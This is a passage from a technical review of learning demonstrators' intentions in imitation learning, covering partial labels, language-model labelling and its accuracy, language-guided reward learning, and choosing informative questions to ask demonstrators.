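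In their later work on dog motion capture, Fu and colleagues labelled less than 5% of the data by hand. They also dropped Gumbel-Softmax and set the code prior to Q's average prediction on the unlabelled recordings. This is simpler, but it makes the KL part of the sharpening term zero whatever Q predicts, so only the labels stop Q from merging jumps with a more common gait. To compare this with fully labelled training, they used a classifier to supply the missing labels, but it performed poorly on transitions between gaits, where frames may not belong to any of the five categories.

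Ess-InfoGAIL needs a fixed number of categories and labels for each one. If the labels distinguish only left and right passes, a driver who brakes and waits has no code. The sharpening term still rewards Q for confidently classifying that drive as "left" or "right". Labelling drives by exit will produce a code for exits even if the drivers only cared about arriving early. If that code matched further exit labels, it would show that Q had learned the researcher's categories, which may not be the drivers' own.

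### Labels from the demonstrators

Demonstrators can supply the labels themselves. Seo and Unhelkar (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, had 33 people work with a simulated robot to move boxes or clear away rubbish bags. The participants selected their next destination on the screen, which gave the researchers a label for every time step. The method has no information term. It infers the hidden destinations and the policy together, using whatever labels are available. The table shows how often it identified the destination in new recordings, with the same training recordings in every row:

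| Training recordings with labels | Moving boxes | Clearing bags |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | 70% |
| 50% | 84% | 65% |
| 20% | 80% | 58% |
| Random policy, for comparison | 28% | 23% |

In the box-moving task, removing four-fifths of the labels lowered performance by only six percentage points. But collecting the labels changed the task. The program regularly prompted people to choose a destination, and in the box task they could pick up only the box they had selected. Their behaviour therefore had to match their stated intention more closely than it might in ordinary work. The labels also describe the next step rather than a lasting preference.

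*IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) used 66 of these human recordings in a version of the box task that treats the robot as part of the environment. With labels for 20% of the trajectories, the method identified the intention at 60% of time steps, compared with 20% by chance. Its task score was −68.2 with labels and −68.3 without, close to the people's −67.6. A policy can evidently do the task about as well as people even without labels to fix what its codes mean.

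Labels sometimes improve performance too. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) notes that, without labels, several models of a team can explain the same demonstrations. In one of its simulated tasks, labelling 20% of the data raised the average reward from 16.8 to 21.6, compared with 24.1 for the experts. In another, it made almost no difference.

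### Labels and descriptions in language

Vision-language models, which take video or images and produce text, can now label recordings much more cheaply than people can. On a 50-episode test, *FLORA* (2026) reports that its own model costs $0.72 per hour of video, compared with $88.49 for GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting. Its model scored 57.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% on a combined measure of how well they divided the video into steps and described them.

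Accuracy depends on what counts as correct. In *Physical Words* (2026), labels from a GPT model agreed with human labels on 95% of 500 examples. *RoboAtom* (2026) uses a stricter measure that also requires the timing of each action to match closely. Its best model scored 33.8 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 21.4. The errors in *Physical Words* are relevant to intention because most involved ambiguous or incidental movements. For example, the model labelled fingers tapping on a table during a pause as a "click", although there was no button.

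Correct labels may still describe the wrong thing. *YUBI-STAG* (2026) points out that current robot datasets often repeat one label for every demonstration of a task, which cannot separate two strategies for that task. More detailed labels depend on more of the researcher's decisions. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) has a model assign each step to one of 18 actions, with grasping, carrying and releasing an object treated as a single step. Nothing in these labels would train a code to distinguish a careful grasp from a hasty one. *SkillPlug* (2026) adds that the labelled steps may not be the size the policy needs for control.

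Language can also specify what matters to the demonstrator. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose among rewards that fit the same demonstration. Suppose a robot arm carrying coffee takes a detour that keeps it away from a laptop but brings it closer to a person. The instruction "stay away from the laptop" identifies the intended reward. A language model reads the instruction and marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then penalises the reward function if it changes when the other numbers change. In simulation, a standard method that only gave the instruction to the reward network needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

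People often give incomplete instructions, such as "stay away" without saying from what. The language model fills in the missing part by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path and inferring what the demonstrator was avoiding. In a test where only one preference applied at a time, it recovered the right instruction 76.4% of the time. This makes the words less independent as evidence, because the demonstration helps determine what they mean. If the same detour avoids both the laptop and a person, for example, "stay away" is not enough to determine which one mattered.

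Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers the model marked as relevant were irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues therefore penalise dependence on the unmarked numbers instead of deleting them, which limits the damage from mistakes.

### Asking about the cases that matter

Labelling recordings at random wastes effort on cases where the candidate codes already agree. Suppose one training run produces a goal code for the drivers at the fork and another produces a speed code. The researcher could show a driver one of their fast drives and one of their slow drives to exit A, and ask whether they had the same aim in both. The goal code implies "yes" and the speed code implies "no", so if both codes are equally plausible, a reliable answer gives 1 bit of information about which is right. Asking about a fast drive to A and a slow drive to B would give none, because both codes imply "no".

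If drivers answer wrongly one time in ten, each answer provides 0.53 bits. The majority of three independent answers would be wrong 2.8% of the time. But one driver's errors may not be independent, since someone who misremembers a journey may do so every time they are asked.

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) choose questions on the same principle in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*. Their program asks people to rank several robot trajectories, and picks the set whose ranking should provide the most information about a mixture of reward functions. The reward function behind each answer is unknown.

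They use rankings because comparisons of two trajectories can fail to reveal a mixture. Suppose half the people prefer X to Y to Z, and the other half have the opposite order. People then split evenly on every pair, just as they would if nobody had a preference. Full rankings reveal the difference, because only two of the six possible orders occur. Under their model of how people choose, rankings of six trajectories are enough to identify two reward functions, and rankings of eight trajectories are enough to identify six.

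Myers and colleagues also explain that ready-made labels can be a poor substitute because it is unclear which driving should count as "aggressive" or "timid". Asking whether two drives had the same aim avoids imposing these categories, whereas "Which exit did you want?" assumes that the exit mattered. The same-aim question still assumes that one of the candidate codes is right, so drivers should be able to explain an answer that fits neither.

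Answering questions takes the demonstrator's time, and recent tests have asked only a few. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants answered ten per task about how a robot should carry a mug. The researchers had told them the objectives beforehand, including keeping the mug upright and staying away from the laptop, so the learned reward could be checked against a known answer. However, the study tested how well people could convey a preference they had been given. A driver asked about last week's journey would first have to remember their aim.
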